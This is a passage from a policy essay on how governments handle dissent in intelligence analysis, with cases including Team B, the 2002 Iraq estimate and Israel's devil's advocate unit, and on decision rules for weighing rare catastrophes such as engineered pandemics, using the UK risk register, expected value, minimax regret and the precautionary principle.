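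Some senators defended the exercise. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with those estimates. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right about the Soviet Union.

Critics need to disagree with what they are criticising, but this means a reader learns little from their conclusion alone. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that an official estimate is too mild. Committed critics would probably call it too mild either way, perhaps 95% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't, so their report should raise the minister's figure only to about 31%. If an open-minded team would call it too mild 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't, a report from them with the same conclusion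 should raise the figure to about 63%. The committed critics' evidence may still be valuable, but somebody has to check it.

Hawkish views were already well represented in 1976. Senator Gary Hart pointed out that the Defense Department had more people working on that year's estimate than either the CIA or the State Department, and the military services could already dissent. The official estimates later also became too alarming. Garthoff reports that the actual number of Soviet warheads was below the lowest figure in the official range in every year from 1978 to 1985, so a dovish team might have been more useful by then.

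### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, during the debate over war with Iraq, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked the intelligence agencies for a national estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies had never written one devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. They finished it in about three weeks. Its *Key Judgments* (2002) stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

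The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the majority about Iraq's nuclear programme. Much of the case that Iraq was restarting the programme rested on aluminium tubes it had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while the bureau considered artillery rockets far more likely. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed many of America's centrifuge experts, also doubted the CIA's explanation, although it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was restarting the programme. The main text gave the majority view, and the bureau's view went into a box at the end of the key judgements. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had wanted the tubes for rockets.

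In October 2002 the government released a shorter, unclassified version of the estimate that left out the dissents by the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force, as Carnegie Endowment (2004) showed by comparing the two. The public version also dropped the words "We judge" from the sentence "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological weapons] agents". The Senate committee concluded that such changes had misrepresented the agencies' views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Members of Congress could read the full estimate, but few reportedly did. Bob Graham, who then chaired the Senate committee, later said that reading it had led him to vote against the war.

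No agency dissented from the claim that Iraq had biological weapons. The estimate also described mobile facilities for making them, according to a presidential commission's *Case Study* of Iraq. The claim about the mobile facilities came mainly from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. The CIA had not interviewed him. The State Department's bureau was right about the tubes but did not object here, and a dissenting note can only record doubts that an agency already has. A devil's advocate might have helped more by asking who had met the source.

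### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack in October 1973. The next year, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to check and contradict its own assessments, according to Al Majalla. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is true". *7 October* (Bar, 2024) describes how, by October 2023, the unit had lost officers and most of its influence, and its commander held a lower rank than before. The Cipher Brief reported that only a handful of staff remained.

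On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing an Israeli television report, describes four warnings that the unit's head gave in the three weeks before the attack. He sent notes to military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and took part in a debate before the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority was recovering.

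This account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, but the notes he cites have dates and recipients that an inquiry could check. His warning, as reported, was strategic and didn't specify a day or method. The Jerusalem Post reports that the military's investigations mainly blamed a general failure to consider that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. Leaders who believed the officer might therefore have prepared for a much smaller attack.

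Other people had more specific information. Lawfare describes a young non-commissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets. When a sergeant in signals intelligence raised the alarm, a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me", according to IDA, an American defence research institute. As in the hidden-profile experiments, the information was spread across different people, one of whom had explained why Hamas might attack soon while others had seen how it might do so.

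A stronger unit might not have been enough. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that political leaders' worldviews and priorities determine which warnings they challenge, discount or ignore. Israel's leaders believed Hamas was deterred, and the officer was asking them to give up a belief their policy depended on.

### Does assigned dissent help?

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan tested some of these methods by giving groups of students the same business case and changing how they argued about it. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members drew up recommendations for the others to criticise. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the critics also had to offer a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The remaining groups worked towards consensus.

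Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, two kinds of organised argument, both led to better recommendations than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry was the better of the two at exposing the assumptions behind a plan. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to keep working together.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found a similar pattern among fast-rising middle managers. The groups that argued made better decisions but accepted them less readily, and they needed less time with practice. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) offers an explanation. The groups that argued produced significantly better recommendations than their average member, while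 the consensus groups didn't, so argument apparently helped groups use their members' abilities.

It is less clear which form of argument works best. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups. This time devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate did better than people who received only an expert's recommendation, but found no such clear advantage for dialectical inquiry.

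These studies mostly compared an assigned critic with no critic. Nemeth compared an assigned critic with authentic dissent, disagreement voiced by someone who believes it. In her first experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. Everyone favoured a low sum, but the messages they saw from the others had been written in advance. In some groups, one person appeared to argue for a high sum out of conviction, while in others the same arguments came from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

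People who faced the apparently sincere dissenter considered both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their own position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a better devil's advocate could match an authentic dissenter. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same dissenting comments in every group. The accomplice was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. In one version the group did not know the advocate's real opinion, in another it knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, and in the third it knew that the advocate really believed the dissenting view.

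Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed the argument.

The Israeli officer was in a similar position. He seems to have meant what he wrote, but contradicting the official view was his job, and his readers could easily have treated his notes as routine. The comparison has limits, because Nemeth's team counted ideas in a short conversation between strangers and did not measure whether anyone reached a correct decision about a real danger.

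A study of 201 employees and managers supports the same ranking. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put them into groups of three. In some groups everybody began with the same preference, and in others one person disagreed. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. The researchers then measured whether groups looked mainly for information that confirmed their first choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

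An agency should therefore look first for people who already disagree, and assign a critic only if it can't find any. An assigned critic is probably better than none, since Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible. But a manager with a sincere dissenter on staff should let her speak for herself and not call her a devil's advocate.

### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies taught the analysis of competing hypotheses for years with little evidence that it worked. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested it on 50 intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in the method and used it, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts judged how likely it was that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, and the researchers could calculate the correct answers.

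The trained group was better at recognising which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers then cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and combining the adjusted answers of several analysts. In a related paper, *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that trained analysts skipped some of the method's steps, and found mixed evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation.

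The grid may be part of the trouble. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory is making weapons and a 90% chance that it is making vaccines. She learns three unrelated facts, each of which would turn up at 90% of weapons laboratories and 30% of vaccine laboratories. All three are consistent with both explanations, so in a simple grid none of them counts against either. But each fact is three times as likely at a weapons laboratory, so together they multiply the odds that it is making weapons by 27, from 1:9 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

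Heuer did tell analysts to concentrate on evidence that distinguishes between the explanations, and a careful user could avoid this mistake. The experiments also used a tidy problem with known frequencies, which analysts rarely have in real intelligence work. The grid may still be useful for showing a colleague which explanations the analyst considered. But the use of an approved technique is weak evidence that an assessment is accurate.

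### Getting leaders to listen

Dissent easily becomes a ritual. George Ball, a senior diplomat, opposed escalating the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy in the White House, wrote in 1968 that officials had encouraged Ball to act as the in-house devil's advocate and had listened to him politely. Ball could feel he had done his duty and his colleagues could feel they had heard the other side, but the escalation continued. A unit that objects to every assessment has a similar problem, because its readers can't tell which objections it considers serious.

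Dissent is also harder for junior people. A sergeant has to persuade a lieutenant colonel, and the CIA's junior specialists had to argue against Team B's professors. An agency can give dissenters direct access to its head, or send a senior person to help them present their case. It can also collect written opinions before the most senior person present speaks.

A dissenter also needs an answer. The recipients of the Israeli notes could apparently ignore them without explaining why. The Dissent Channel promises a reply, which is better because somebody has to read the argument closely enough to respond. But even a prompt reply may come too late or lead to too little action. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan state could collapse soon after American forces left. Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, read their message and replied, but Kabul fell in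 mid-August, about a month after they sent it.

A useful reply to dissent would state which part of the argument the leaders reject and what evidence would change their minds. If an agency thinks untrained people can't make a virus with an AI model's help, it could agree with its dissenters on a laboratory test and on what result would count as evidence against its view. It could also record both sides' forecasts and score them later. Leaders could then judge dissenters by their record as well as their rank, and see who is often right and who always predicts disaster.

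Finally, the dissent has to appear wherever the judgement does. If the public paper on Iraq had included even one sentence about the tubes, journalists and voters could have asked about them.

### When leaders want a particular answer

Politicisation can happen even when an agency has good procedures. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the US Secretary of Defense, publicly claimed that a new version of the Soviet SS-9 missile carried several warheads able to strike separate targets. A draft national estimate concluded that it did not. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, asked the Director of Central Intelligence, Richard Helms, to reconsider. The analysts changed the wording but kept the finding, which turned out to be right.

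A few months later Laird's office objected to a different passage, which stated that the Soviet Union would not find it feasible to acquire the ability to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. According to Garthoff's history for the CIA, Helms removed the passage and the State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a dissent. The bureau could do this because it answered to the Secretary of State, not to Helms or Laird.

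Pressure on analysts is often hard to see. The Senate committee and the presidential commission that studied the Iraq estimate found no evidence that officials had made analysts change their judgements. Paul Pillar, who had been the senior analyst for the Middle East, argued in 2006 that officials didn't need to, because analysts already knew which conclusions the administration would welcome. He said this affected which questions they worked on and how hard they resisted weak claims.

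Analysts can also slant their work against a government whose policies they oppose. In January 2021, two months after the US election, the intelligence agencies' ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported on assessments of foreign interference in the vote. He found that some analysts had been reluctant to describe China's actions as interference because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies. He also heard complaints that officials had softened or delayed intelligence about Russia.

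In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council. The council had recently contradicted President Trump's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics saw the dismissals as an example of it. There is a similar dispute over the closing of the council's Strategic Futures Group. Whatever the motives, other analysts could conclude that they might lose their jobs for an unwelcome judgement.

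### Protecting people who report dangers at AI companies

Some of the people best placed to dissent about AI work for the companies developing it, not for the government. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this policy after the news site Vox revealed it. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

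California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to deal with it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report breaches of the law itself.

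Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, which is a firmer duty to reply than most intelligence analysts are owed.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That law would give her little protection if the model was dangerous but the company had broken no rule. The attorney general's office also needs people who can understand a technical report about a virus or an AI model, or who can quickly send it to someone who does.

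US federal law has separate protections for people who report problems such as securities fraud and unsafe workplaces. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people nationwide who report AI-related dangers or violations of law, and would stop companies from using contracts to waive that protection. In the European Union, whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Britain's general whistleblowing law already protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to somebody's health or safety, if the disclosure is in the public interest and goes to a suitable recipient.

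Even where the law protects whistleblowers well, secrecy remains a problem. An employee may need to show officials how a model helps someone make a pathogen, and publishing that evidence would be dangerous. Confidential channels to government are therefore more valuable here than for most corporate wrongdoing, which a whistleblower can take to a newspaper with less risk to the public.

### Indecision and cranks

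Leaders can hear dissent and still decide without waiting for agreement, though they sometimes complain that organised dissent leaves them unable to decide. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, analysts disagreed widely on whether he was in the house. A red team that reviewed the evidence put the chance as low as 40%, while some other analysts were over 90% sure. President Obama heard the range and ordered the raid. Organised dissent does take time, however, and the experiments found that people accept a contested decision less readily.

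He had a deadline for his choice, and a government can set one for slower decisions too. In an outbreak, for example, a health minister could give dissenters until the evening to make their case and then act the next morning. Officials would keep the objections on file and review the decision if the evidence changed.

The other worry is that a formal right to dissent gives cranks a platform. Nemeth answers that even a mistaken dissenter makes other people think more freely. She explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so one challenger can free the rest. *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) reports that in the hidden-profile experiment with 135 groups, early disagreement helped even when no member started with the right answer.

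That is reassuring for a discussion inside a committee, where the others can weigh the argument and reject it, but less so when a mistaken view reaches the newspapers or affects the defence budget, as Team B's did. Officials could have limited the damage by asking the team for forecasts that they could check sooner. A prediction of 500 bombers by 1984 implies a production rate, which analysts could have checked within a year or two against satellite pictures of the factory.

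## Deciding how much to spend on an unlikely disaster

Officials have to weigh spending on preparations for an engineered pandemic against spending on floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. Many governments start by listing such dangers in a national risk register and scoring each one for likelihood and harm, which puts them in a rough order. To decide how much to spend, officials also need a rule for weighing a certain cost today against a loss that may never come. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules, and their results differ most for events that are both rare and enormous.

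### How the UK scores its risks

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a secret government assessment. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely variations. It then estimates the chance of that scenario happening at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

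Officials also score the harm on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results into one number. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives these bands, with deaths and economic cost as examples of harm:

| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
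| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

These bands separate small probabilities better than the American intelligence scale does, but the highest band for deaths and the lowest band for likelihood are both very wide. A disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as Covid, which killed more than 200,000 in the UK, and so would one that killed 20 million. A chance of 1 in 600 and a chance of 1 in a million both score 1 for likelihood. A risk with the lowest likelihood score and the highest harm score could therefore be a modest problem or the most important one on the list.

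The two periods also make the risks harder to compare. A 1% chance over two years is about 0.5% a year, while a 1% chance over five years is about 0.2% a year. The chart can therefore show a terrorist attack and an accident at the same likelihood when the attack is two and a half times as likely in any given year.

### Where AI and engineered pathogens appear

The 2026 guide gives a pandemic the top score for harm and a 5–25% chance of happening within five years, or roughly 1% to 5.6% a year if the risk is constant. In its scenario, an unknown pathogen sickens up to half the population.

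The register has no separate entry for an engineered pandemic. This matters little for responding to one, because the government plans for consequences that many disasters share, and hospitals need beds whatever the virus's origin. It matters more for prevention, because screening orders of synthetic DNA might stop an attacker but would do nothing about a virus that spreads to people from bats. A single score for all pandemics therefore can't show how much the screening is worth.

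The UK government classes deliberate releases under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In 2025 it scored the larger attacks as catastrophic, with a 0.2–1% chance over two years, and the 2026 chart appears to move them below 0.2%. Officials group the most sensitive scenarios and publish only their average score, so outsiders can't tell how much of the risk is biological. The 2025 edition lists accidental releases from laboratories separately, with a chance below 0.2% over five years. It scores their harm as "limited", which corresponds to 9–40 deaths, so the scenario evidently doesn't cover an accident that starts a pandemic.

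The UK government covers AI mostly in a different document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. The analysis covers 26 such risks, including the growth of engineering biology. It mentions that people may use frontier AI to design biological weapons, but gives no likelihood or harm scores, because officials thought that estimating probabilities works less well for lasting, widespread problems.

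That is reasonable for AI's effect on jobs but not for a sudden event, such as AI agents breaking into hospital networks. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained that the register's acute risks, which are sudden and need an emergency response, didn't include AI. The 2026 edition partly addresses this by adding seven risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links these attacks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. A minister can't use the national chart to compare a flood with losing control of an AI system, because loss-of-control scenarios are in a separate register at the science department, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

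Even a perfect risk chart would not be enough to set a budget, because it leaves out how much each remedy costs and how well it works. For example, there may be no known way to reduce the most alarming risk.

### Expected value

In an invented example, a programme of vaccine research and disease monitoring costs $2 billion a year and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion pandemic by a fifth.

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A fifth of $5 trillion is $1 trillion, so the programme's expected benefit each year is the yearly chance of the pandemic multiplied by $1 trillion. The programme breaks even when that equals its cost:

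break-even chance = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss) = $2 billion ÷ (0.2 × $5 trillion) = 0.2%

If the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.05%, the expected benefit is $0.5 billion a year and the programme makes a net loss of $1.5 billion. If the chance is 1.5%, the expected benefit is $15 billion and the net gain is $13 billion.

To use this rule, the minister only has to judge whether the chance of the disaster is above or below 0.2%. If one group of experts says 0.05% and another says 1.5%, she needs just over 10% confidence in the second group to justify the programme, because a one-in-ten chance of gaining $13 billion nearly balances a nine-in-ten chance of losing $1.5 billion.

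A similar calculation gives a rough check on real spending. The UK has promised about £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, according to Defence Online (2026). The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, estimated that the government's covid measures cost about £376 billion. If the chance of another such bill is 5% over five years, the bottom of the register's range, its expected cost is £18.8 billion. The promised £2.83 billion would then pay for itself within five years if it cut that expected cost by about 15%. If the chance is 25%, a 3% cut would be enough. The cut needed is probably smaller still, because the laboratories should last much longer than five years and the calculation leaves out the value of lives.

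The dollar value assigned to lives can make up most of the estimated loss. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023. At that value, about 380,000 deaths would account for all $5 trillion in the invented example, without counting any damage to the economy.

An expected-value calculation needs the probability of the disaster, the loss it would cause and an estimate of how much the programme reduces the risk. People tend to argue about the probability and accept the estimate of how well the programme works. But if the programme cuts the risk by a tenth instead of a fifth, the probability of disaster at which it breaks even doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. A programme whose expected benefit exceeds its cost may still not be the best use of the money, since another one might save more for the same $2 billion.

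The rule also treats one loss of $5 trillion as equal to a thousand losses of $5 billion. Most people would disagree, because a country can absorb the small losses one at a time, while a huge one might bankrupt firms and overwhelm hospitals. Counting only expected dollars therefore makes insurance against the huge loss look less valuable than it is.

### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, proposed a rule in 1951 for people who don't want to assign probabilities. The decision-maker lists the possible situations and works out the regret for each choice, which is how much worse it does than the best choice available in that situation. She then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. In the invented example, the situations are the two expert estimates:

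| Choice | Regret if the chance is 0.05% | Regret if the chance is 1.5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the programme | $1.5 billion | None | $1.5 billion |
| Decline it | None | $13 billion | $13 billion |

The minister should adopt the programme. She doesn't have to decide which experts to believe, but the result depends heavily on whose estimates she chooses to include. With the lowest estimate at 0.05%, any highest estimate above 0.35% is enough to justify the programme, so an advocate can win the argument by finding one expert whose estimate is above that level.

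Using the rule can also amount to assuming equal probabilities. With two choices and two situations, comparing a regret of $1.5 billion with one of $13 billion leads to the same choice as calculating expected value with a 50% chance that each estimate is right. The minister may have good reason to trust one group more, but the rule doesn't use that information.

A stranger fault appears when there are more choices. Suppose officials also offer a larger programme that costs $9.5 billion and cuts the risk by two-fifths. If the minister has ruled out doing nothing, the larger programme's greatest regret is $7 billion and the smaller one's is $7.5 billion, so she should choose the larger. If she allows doing nothing as an option, the larger programme's greatest regret rises to $8.5 billion, because at a chance of 0.05% it would have been better to spend nothing, so she should choose the smaller.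 Adding the option of doing nothing changes which programme she should choose, even though that option's own greatest regret, $20.5 billion, is by far the highest of the three.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The example so far has assumed that a pandemic costs exactly $5 trillion, but real pandemics vary enormously. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a million people, a 0.1% chance of one that kills 10 million, and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 100 million. Each adds 10,000 deaths a year to the expected total, so the rarest disasters matter as much as the most common ones.

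Statisticians say such losses have a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls slowly as the loss grows. Human heights have a thin tail, so nobody needs to plan for a person five metres tall. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined about 70 historical epidemics and found that the death tolls had a very fat tail.

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed how a fat tail can make cost-benefit analysis fail. He was writing about climate change, but his argument applies to other risks too. People who have only a few observations can't be sure how widely outcomes vary. This uncertainty produces the fat tail, because they have to assign some probability to extremes far beyond anything they have seen.

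Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that a given loss hurts people more the poorer they are. In one common version, a fall in consumption to a tenth of its present level does 9 units of harm, a fall to a hundredth does 99 and a fall to a thousandth does 999. Suppose the chances of these falls are 1%, 0.2% and 0.04%. Multiplying each harm by its chance gives about 0.09, 0.20 and 0.40. These contributions to the expected harm roughly double at each step, and if the pattern continues, the expected harm has no limit. A society that followed this calculation would give up almost everything it has today for slightly more protection. He called this result the dismal theorem.

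In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), the Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the probability of worse outcomes falls slowly enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption also implies that people would pay any amount to remove a minute chance of a fatal asteroid strike, which nobody does. Nordhaus added that societies can learn that a danger is growing and change course before the worst happens. This is plausible for a warming climate but less so for a virus that spreads around the world in weeks.

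Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the mathematics. The world's population and economy are finite, so an analyst can always put a ceiling on the loss. But Weitzman reasonably replied that the choice of ceiling may then determine the answer, and that the data offer little basis for that choice.

Suppose, in the invented example, that one in a hundred of these pandemics would cost $500 trillion, more than four years of the world's output, and the rest would still cost $5 trillion. The average loss nearly doubles, to $9.95 trillion, and the break-even chance falls from 0.2% to about 0.1%. British officials who prepare a reasonable worst case exclude highly unlikely variations like this one. Leaving them out helps a hospital manager who needs a single number of beds to plan for, but anyone who uses the same scenario to set a budget will miss about half of the expected loss.

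### Waiting when harm is irreversible

A choice that can be undone has extra value when the decision-maker expects to learn more, because it keeps other options open. Economists call this extra value option value or, in this setting, quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of wild land, and Claude Henry, working separately in France, showed in 1974 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves it out.

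In another invented example, a laboratory has a method for altering a virus and could publish it. There is a 90% chance that publication would be harmless and bring $50 million in medical benefits, and a 10% chance that somebody would misuse the method and cause $400 million of damage. The expected benefit is $45 million and the expected damage is $40 million, so publishing looks $5 million better than keeping the method secret.

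The laboratory could instead wait a year while safety researchers find out whether the method is dangerous. If it is harmless, publishing late is worth only $40 million, because patients have had to wait. If it is dangerous, the laboratory never publishes, and the value is zero. The expected value of waiting is 90% of $40 million, or $36 million, which is $31 million more than that of publishing now.

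Most of that advantage depends on the researchers learning more before they publish. If they would know no more after a year, publishing now would still be better, so anyone who proposes a delay should explain what people will do in the meantime and what they might find out. Delay is also worth little if another laboratory is about to publish the same thing.

Releasing AI models raises the same problem. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, such as DeepSeek's. A company could first offer a model through its own servers and learn from how customers use it before deciding whether to release it for download. In the meantime, it would lose some benefits of openness, including independent research on the model.

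Irreversibility can be a reason to wait as well as a reason to act early. A government that builds a specialised vaccine factory can't get its money back if the threat turns out to be small, and the economist Charles Kolstad showed in the 1990s that sunk costs of this kind can outweigh the argument for acting early. The $2 billion programme is easier to reverse. A minister who starts it can cancel it after a year and lose about $2 billion, but if she waits a year and the pandemic comes, she can't undo the delay. Option value therefore supports starting programmes that are cheap to stop.

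### Robust decision making

The rules so far all require an agreed model, which analysts often lack under deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by the RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, sets out an alternative called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it, instead of predicting the future and then looking for the best plan, as they usually do.

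The people who will make or live with the decision first agree on what they want to achieve, which plans are possible, what they are uncertain about and how these things affect each other. A computer then runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors. Analysts search the results for what the failures have in common, revise the plan to deal with those conditions and run it again. Decision-makers then see what each version costs and where it remains weak, and choose for themselves.

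In a simplified version of the pandemic example, suppose the yearly chance could be 0.05%, 0.3% or 1.5%, the programme could remove 5%, 20% or 40% of the risk, and the loss could be $1 trillion, $5 trillion or $25 trillion. The programme costs more than it saves in 12 of the 27 possible combinations. In 11 of those 12, the chance, the loss or both are at their lowest value, so the main weakness in the case for the programme is that the threat may turn out to be small.

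The designers could therefore choose measures that also reduce ordinary flu, such as cleaner indoor air, which would help even if no pandemic came. Suppose these measures save $1.6 billion a year at no extra cost. The programme would then have to recover only $0.4 billion a year from preventing pandemics, and it would fail in 5 of the 27 futures. The minister's plan would depend much less on the argument about probabilities, which remains unsettled.

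Planners have used the method mostly for water supplies, flood defences and coasts. In Southern California, Lempert and his colleagues tested a water agency's long-term plan against hundreds of possible futures and found that it was most vulnerable to a combination of a much drier climate, less water soaking into the ground and less imported water. The agency could then watch for those conditions and prepare extra measures. However, nobody can model how a more capable chatbot leads to an attack as well as water planners can model how rain reaches a reservoir.

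Failure in 5 of the 27 futures doesn't mean an 18.5% chance of failure, because the futures are not equally likely. An analyst could make the programme look worse by adding several more low values for the yearly chance, without having learned anything new. The test also covers only the futures that someone thought to include.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that protection should not wait for proof that something is dangerous. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments accepted a mild version, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version is hard to object to, but it gives officials little guidance, since they still have to work out which measures are cost-effective.

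A group of scientists and campaigners adopted a stronger version of the precautionary principle in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the link between cause and effect is not fully established, and they put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Under this version, a company would have to show that its new AI model is safe before releasing it.

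The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing because precautions carry risks too. A ban on AI tools for designing proteins might stop a weapon, but it might also delay a vaccine. Since banning the tools and allowing them could both harm health, the principle, applied consistently, would rule out both. In his view, people don't notice this because they overlook dangers that don't come easily to mind.

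A real case partly supports him. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, more dangerous. The pause also stopped work on infecting mice with MERS, which scientists needed to test treatments, so the precaution created a risk of its own. Within about two months officials had exempted several projects. The principle didn't paralyse them, but they needed some other basis for deciding which research to pause.

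Sunstein proposes a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for cases where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign reliable probabilities. Officials should then favour the policy with the least bad worst case, an approach that decision theorists call maximin. They should still count the costs, prefer the cheapest effective measure and check whether the precaution could itself cause a disaster.

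This is a clear improvement, but the result depends on what "worst case" means. In the invented example, the worst outcome is a $5 trillion pandemic with or without the programme, because the programme makes the pandemic less likely but no less severe. Under a literal reading of maximin, the minister should decline, since funding the programme would add $2 billion to her losses if the pandemic still happened. If she instead takes the worst case to be the more alarming estimate of the risk, 1.5% a year, she should fund the programme, because it lowers her expected yearly cost from $75 billion to $62 billion. Maximin is easier to apply to measures such as mask stockpiles, which make the worst outcome less severe.

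The principle also needs some test of which dangers are plausible enough to count, because people can imagine a terrible worst case for almost any activity. Officials who apply such a test are still using a rough estimate of probability.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

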